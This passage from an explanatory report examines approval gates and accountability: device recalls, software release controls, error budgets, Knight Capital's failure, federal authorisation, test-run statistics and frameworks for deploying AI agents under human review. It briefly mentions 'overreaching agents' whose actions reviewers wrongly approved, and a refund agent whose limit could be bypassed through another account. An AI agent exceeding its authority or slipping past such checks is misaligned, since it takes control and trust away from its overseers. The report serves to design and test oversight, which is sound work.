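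The person must ensure that the company checks each device properly before releasing it, keeps the technical file and declaration of conformity up to date, monitors devices after sale, and reports serious incidents. If several people share the job, the company must write down who is responsible for what. That rule would have helped at the Hyatt Regency, where the engineer and the steel company each thought the other had designed the connections.

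The company must not put this person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly, even if they aren't an employee. The rule covers a lost bonus or promotion as well as dismissal, so it could address the kind of pressure Boeing's authorised employees reported. But it is difficult to prove that a bonus shrank because of a refusal, and Article 15 doesn't explicitly give the person a veto. It also sets no personal fine and leaves any individual penalties to national law.

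Unlike a senior manager at a British bank, the person doesn't need the regulator's approval, so the retailer could create a similar role fairly easily. It might appoint someone outside customer service to confirm that the refund agent's tests took place, keep the approval file and read the complaints. The head of customer service would still decide whether to accept the losses, but someone else would also know whether anyone had tested the daily limit.

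### Which devices companies recall

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a device that breaks the rules or could cause harm. Recalls are the most obvious measure of whether approval works, and two studies have examined them for AI devices.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%).

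| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one, but the gap shrinks once Ren and colleagues allow for other differences between the devices. For a typical X-ray or scanning device with no reported safety problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. The uncertainty is large, with ranges of roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%. The estimated risk was 39% higher when information about studies was missing, but the range for that figure includes no increase.

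Whether a device included hardware made a bigger difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. For example, a scanner's power supply can fail, and better clinical evidence about its AI wouldn't prevent that.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Those 60 accounted for 182 recalls, because Lee and colleagues counted each device in each recall separately. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation as for devices with it. These findings don't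 independently confirm the other study, since both used the FDA's list of AI devices and so cover mostly the same products.

The odds were also 5.9 times as high for devices from companies listed on a stock exchange. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, which would fit the evidence on schedule pressure. But the study doesn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and of two equally reliable devices, the one used more will usually fail more times. A big company may recall more devices because it sells more of them, or because it has more staff looking for faults.

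Comparing the FDA's two main routes has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues cite a finding by Dubin and colleagues (2021) that most recalls of high-risk devices involved products with 510(k) clearance. But most devices take that route, so the finding doesn't show that devices cleared this way are more dangerous. Devices need premarket approval because they are riskier, so even equal recall rates wouldn't mean that the two reviews were equally good.

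Recalls are an imperfect measure. A company that recalls a device promptly may be safer than one that hides the fault, as Synthes did. Lee and colleagues also couldn't count software updates that fixed a problem but weren't called recalls, and AI companies could fix many of their mistakes with such updates.

### Separating the signature from the review

Every lawful 510(k) clearance requires a signed statement of truthfulness, so recalled and unrecalled devices both have one, and recall statistics can't show what the signature contributed. A device may work well because of the testing, the FDA's questions or a good engineer. The FDA says that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into products", because it depends on the design and on control of manufacturing.

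The criminal cases are more informative about signatures, but they mostly show that a written statement to a regulator is useful evidence against someone who lies in it. Magellan's head of quality pleaded guilty to making false statements in her filings to the FDA. Without those filings, prosecutors would have needed other evidence of what she knew and whom she misled. An approver who honestly overlooks a fault has made no false statement. The Park doctrine could still apply to them, but prosecutors use it too rarely for anyone to measure its effect on how carefully executives read what they sign.

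The new quality rules create a chance to test whether independent reviewers reduce recalls, because some companies will probably keep an independent person in every design review and others will stop. Suppose that such a reviewer reduces the share of devices recalled from 6% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 1,900 devices with an independent reviewer and 1,900 without. The FDA's list had only 1,357 AI devices at a recent count, so they would have to include devices without AI as well. They would also need to know who attended the reviews, which companies don't publish. FDA inspectors can already ask to see those records, so the agency could start collecting this information now.

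## Operational data: approval gates for software releases

A release gate is a check that a software change must pass before it reaches users. Software teams approve changes far more often than engineers or device makers do, sometimes many times a day. Their tools record who approved each change and whether it failed, so researchers can compare how failed and successful changes were approved.

Suppose an engineer changes the refund agent's software so that it can recognise orders that arrive in two parcels. The change could meet several gates:

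1. In peer code review, a colleague reads the change and must approve it before it joins the main version of the software.
2. A change advisory board, made up of managers and specialists from outside the team, decides whether the change may go live.
3. A production readiness review covers a whole service, usually before its first launch. At Google, reliability engineers check the monitoring, spare capacity and emergency procedures before they agree to look after the service.
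4. In a staged rollout, a small share of customers gets the change first. If errors rise above a set level, the system automatically restores the previous version.
5. An error budget limits how much a service may fail over a period. Once the team has used it up, releases stop.

Reviewers in a readiness review have an unusually good reason to be careful, because if they accept a weak service, its alarms will wake them at night. Staged rollouts need less judgement on the day of release, but they work less well for failures that restoring the old software can't undo, such as mistaken refunds the agent has already paid.

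### Spending an error budget

Suppose a service should work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. A bad release on day 5 takes the service down for 30 minutes, and another on day 12 takes it down for 15. The total of 45 minutes exceeds the limit. Under an example policy published by Google's engineers, the team must then stop all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If the team always counts the last 30 days, normal releases can resume about three weeks after the second outage, when the first is no longer counted.

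Developers and reliability engineers agree on the reliability target in advance. This gives developers a reason to test carefully, since a careless release uses up some of the downtime budget, which they may want later. A person can still overrule the budget, and in Google's example the chief technology officer settles disputes about it.

The retailer could judge the refund agent by its wrongful refunds and set the limit at the $3,000 a month it has agreed to accept. Uptime wouldn't reveal these losses, because an agent can run without interruption while paying every fraudulent claim. If losses reach $3,000 on the 18th, staff could release only repairs and a support worker would have to approve every refund until the end of the month. Someone in finance should count the losses, because a team that wants to release a new feature might record wrongful refunds as goodwill gestures.

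### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known research on approval boards comes from DORA, a group at Google that surveys software professionals. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, almost 1,000 people reported how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the teams recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. DORA used these answers to sort the teams into four groups.

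Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but did find support for an indirect link with more failures. Approvals slow releases, so teams put more changes into each one, and larger releases are riskier.

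Three of the researchers behind DORA had gone further in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. In a passage that Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes, they call approval by an outside body "worse than having no change approval process at all". The surveys can't support such a strong conclusion, for several reasons:

- Companies often create a board after a series of bad releases, so the failures may have caused the board. DORA itself observes that organisations respond to problems by adding approvals.
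- DORA's lowest group consists partly of teams that release slowly. A board that takes two weeks to approve a change pushes a team towards that group even if it prevents every failure.
- Companies with more than 5,000 employees did worse in the survey, and they probably have more boards as well.
- DORA found respondents through email lists, social media and their colleagues. It acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to people familiar with DevOps, a way of working that favours small, frequent releases. Many of them may have disliked boards already.

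The survey also measured failure rates very roughly. Its best category covered teams whose changes failed 0 to 15% of the time, so a team whose board cut failures from 4% to 2% would have given the same answer.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Of these, 1.6% caused an incident. The figure was 3.8% for changes the firms classed as major, although these usually got more scrutiny. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none all year.

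The boards may not be to blame for this, because major changes, such as TSB's migration, are more complicated to begin with. A board that never rejects a change may also be working well if teams fix their weak proposals before the meeting. The FCA suggests that many boards do more to coordinate changes than to check their quality, which is useful when it stops two teams from changing the same system on the same night. Emergency changes, which go through some of the usual steps faster, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time. That figure may be too low, because staff don't always record a new incident when they are already dealing with one.

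The evidence also doesn't count against approval in general. Firms whose arrangements for governing changes were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that effective change management correlates strongly with system availability, but sending every change to a board does not.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review and automated tests for individual changes, with extra scrutiny for risky ones. It suggests keeping approval boards for decisions such as whether launching sooner is worth the business risk. This approach would suit the retailer, where a colleague could approve a correction to how the agent reads dates, while a senior person decides whether the agent may issue store credit.

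A large firm could test whether its board prevents failures by sending a random half of its routine changes to the board and the other half only to peer review. If the board cut incidents from 1.6% to 1.2% of changes, the firm would need about 13,500 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average firm in the FCA's review made 35,000 changes in a year, so a firm that size could have a result within ten months.

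### More code from AI

AI tools let programmers produce more changes, and every change has to pass the approval gates. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of releases and a 7.2% rise in instability. Instability here means that more releases need immediate repair or happen only because something broke.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI adoption was now associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability. DORA also found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm instability does to products or to employees' wellbeing. This counts against the argument that the instability is acceptable because teams with AI can repair things faster. This survey was also taken at a single point in time, so teams with unstable software may have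 turned to AI for help.

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier that makes strong teams better and struggling teams worse. A May 2026 DORA report apparently reaches the same conclusion. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a podcast summary, lists weak reviews among the things that make AI's effects worse. It also mentions a dip in productivity during the first one to three months.

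Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) describes wider pressure on reviewers, based on a report by JetBrains, which sells programming tools.

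An error budget can help when reviewers are overloaded because it only requires someone to measure failures, whereas senior sign-off of the kind that Amazon reportedly introduced relies on a busy engineer noticing a problem. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 2% of them fail, and each failure lasts 15 minutes. The failures total 30 minutes, which is within the 43-minute budget. If AI raises the number of changes to 220 and the failure rate and duration stay the same, the total rises to 66 minutes, which exceeds the budget, and releases stop.

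### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. A technician forgot to copy the software to one of eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. When the market opened, the server began sending orders without recording that other traders had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders and lost more than $460 million.

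In its October 2013 order, the SEC described several missed chances to prevent this. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Similarly, the retailer's daily limit on refunds wouldn't stop any refunds if it existed only on the approval form.

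Knight's attempt to undo the release made matters worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. An automatic rollback could have had the same effect, because it restores the previous version whether or not that version is safe.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million. SEC rules required Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, to certify every year that the firm's risk controls complied with those rules. The SEC found the 2012 certification defective because it didn't state that the controls complied. It took action against the firm but not against Joyce.

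With a properly worded certificate, the eighth server would still have been missing the software. The certificate could have helped if Joyce had asked someone to show him the $2 million limit stopping an order before he signed. But he could also have signed it without asking, and the outcome would have been the same.

### The form that software suppliers had to sign

The US government later tried requiring a similar signature on a much larger scale. After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered agencies to buy software only from suppliers that developed it securely. A 2022 policy required the suppliers to attest to this, and CISA published the standard form in March 2024. Either the chief executive or an employee with the authority to bind the company had to sign it.

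The signer confirmed, among other things, that the company protected the systems it used to build its software, made an effort to check where its components came from, and used automated tools to look for security flaws. A deliberately false statement could be a crime. A company that couldn't confirm everything could give the agency a plan for closing the gaps.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered that suppliers also be required to provide evidence, which CISA would check. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the whole attestation policy, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

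The budget office had a point, because the form covered a company's general practices, and a company with good practices can still release a dangerous update. The requirement for evidence would have partly fixed this by giving CISA something to check. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of security flaws before and after companies signed, so it isn't known whether the form improved anything in the short time it was in use.

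### An official who accepts the risk in writing

Federal authorizing officials decide whether their agencies' computer systems may operate. This decision, called an authorization to operate, is the strongest equivalent of a personal signature in software. Agency staff first classify the system by how much harm a failure could do and choose the safeguards. After an assessor tests the safeguards, staff list the weaknesses they haven't fixed, with a deadline for each, so that the official can see the remaining risk.

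The official must be a senior government employee. Others can prepare the documents, but the official can't delegate the decision. The authorisation applies to one system with defined boundaries, may set conditions, and traditionally lasts up to three years. It can last longer if the agency continuously monitors the system and the official keeps reviewing the results.

For the refund agent, such a document could look like the register entry that expires on 28 February, but it would also specify the model version and state that up to $3,000 a month in wrongful refunds is acceptable.

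Critics of the federal process complain that it takes months, fills hundreds of pages, and describes a system only as it was on the day of the assessment. In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called it archaic and promised to replace it. Agencies have also ignored it. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, found 11 major systems running without a valid authorisation and recommended that the office consider shutting them down. The office kept them running, which shows how little happened when an official hadn't signed. The following year it disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people, though this doesn't show that the missing signatures caused the theft.

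The process has changed since then. In March 2025 the US government announced FedRAMP 20x, a new version of its programme for assessing cloud services, which replaces much of the written description with automated evidence from the supplier's systems. In September the Pentagon announced a new approach to managing cybersecurity risk, with more automation and continuous monitoring. It criticised the old approach for relying on static checklists.

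Automated evidence suits AI agents because their models and instructions change often. A program can confirm every hour that the $100 limit is switched on, but the retailer would still need an official to decide whether quicker refunds are worth $3,000 a month in losses.

### What 300 clean test runs can support

An official who accepts a risk needs some idea of how large it is. The retailer's plan for changes used the approximation 3 ÷ 300 for a test with no failures, which comes from a short calculation. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

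*p* = 3/*n*

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could therefore pass the test and still fail about 100 times a day.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
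| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate could be far below the bound, and for a well-built agent it probably is. But an approver who signs a statement that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support it, not 300. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation is only right if the runs are independent and someone notices every failure. Running the same 30 complaints ten times each gives 300 results, but the retailer learns little from them about a 31st kind of complaint. If the person marking the tests misses half the failures, a clean result means much less.

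Testing several versions of an agent creates a less obvious problem. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a mistake. If the team tests ten versions with that same failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. An approver who sees only that version's results will think it is better than it is. The file should therefore list every version the team tested, and the final version should have to pass a test on new tasks.

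A staged rollout can supply some of the missing runs. If the retailer gives the agent 1% of 10,000 daily complaints, the agent handles 100 real cases a day. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% would take 30 days without a failure, which is longer than most launch schedules allow.

### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

Companies often send an agent's doubtful cases to a person, so the agent's failure rate on its own may not be what the approver most needs to know. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose how much human review an agent needs and then test the agent and reviewers together. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

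They try it on medical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent also states how confident it is. The method, called READY, has five steps:

1. The company sets a target, here that at least 76% of the final answers are correct.
2. The agent works through 750 cases with known answers, which the researchers randomly divide into two halves.
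3. On the first half, they look for the confidence level below which a case should go to a clinician. They choose the cheapest level that beats the target by five percentage points.
4. They freeze that rule.
5. They test it on the second half and calculate a 95% lower bound for the share of correct answers. The agent qualifies only if this pessimistic figure also reaches 76%.

The share of correct answers is a weighted average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to a clinician and got about 83.7% of the rest right. Chatrath and colleagues assume that clinicians get 90% right, so the total is

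0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% ≈ 85.6%

The lower bound was 82.6%, so it qualified. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy when working alone, but needed clinicians for 39.2% of cases because its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably. An approver who saw only the accuracy scores would have expected the two to need the same staffing.

GLM-5.2's result shows why the final test is worth doing. It sent only 10.9% of cases to a clinician and got 76.2% right in total, just above the target, but it failed because the lower bound on its accuracy was 72.5%, below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a clinician, which removes the reason for having an agent.

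The researchers check the chosen rule on a separate second half of the cases because the rule that looks best on the first half may do so partly by luck. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the chosen rules qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it. A company that changes the rule after seeing the final results needs new cases, and one that changes the model or its tools has to run the agent again.

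The assumption about clinicians is the weakest part, because no clinicians reviewed these cases. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they got only 68% right, but GPT-5.4 would qualify only if they got at least 80.5% right. The cases an agent is unsure about are probably harder than average for people too. In the experiment on overreaching agents, participants approved 40% of the actions they should have blocked. Clinicians may well do better, but a company should measure its own reviewers before it relies on them.

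A target of 76% would also be much too low for payments. No rule in this study could exceed 90%, because that was the clinicians' assumed success rate and the agents never did better on the cases they kept. To get 99% of refunds right, a retailer would need more accurate reviewers or a more accurate agent, not just more review.

### Readiness levels

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, is more concerned with whether an agent stays within its authority than with how often it is right. CAGE-1 is a framework for deciding whether a company should deploy an agent, and it has five readiness levels:

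| Level | What the agent may do | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, experimental | Run in an isolated test environment | Answers invented complaints |
| 1, assisted | Find and summarise approved information | Shows a support worker the order and the policy |
| 2, supervised | Prepare actions that a person must approve | Prepares a refund for the worker to approve |
| 3, controlled | Take limited actions within set rules | Pays refunds of up to $100 by itself |
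| 4, assured | Carry out approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with records that allow others to reconstruct each decision | Pays the same refunds, but with proof that the limits held |

The five-level scale of Cuneo and colleagues looks similar, but its levels rise with the agent's freedom. In Sure's scale, moving from level 3 to level 4 depends mainly on better evidence, so the retailer could move up without letting the agent do anything new. Sure advises most companies to start at levels 1 and 2.

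CAGE-1 also scores 12 aspects of an agent, such as its authority and the safety of its tools, from "uncontrolled" to "assured". Before launch, the high-risk aspects should reach at least the level where software enforces the rules. Knight's $2 million limit would have failed this test because it was written down but nothing enforced it.

In one of Sure's invented examples, someone asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the payment system must not send it without that approval. The tester then adds the approval and repeats the request to confirm that the payment goes through. The framework has no results from real companies, so nobody knows whether agents at level 4 lose less money than agents at level 3.

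READY and CAGE-1 cover different parts of what an approver answers for. The retailer would need thousands of varied complaints to estimate how often the refund agent misjudges a claim. A few well-chosen tests can check the $100 limit, because it is ordinary software that should behave the same way every time. A tester could request $101, then many small refunds at once, then a refund through the finance team's account. The third test would have failed at this retailer, and no amount of testing through the agent's own account would have revealed the problem.
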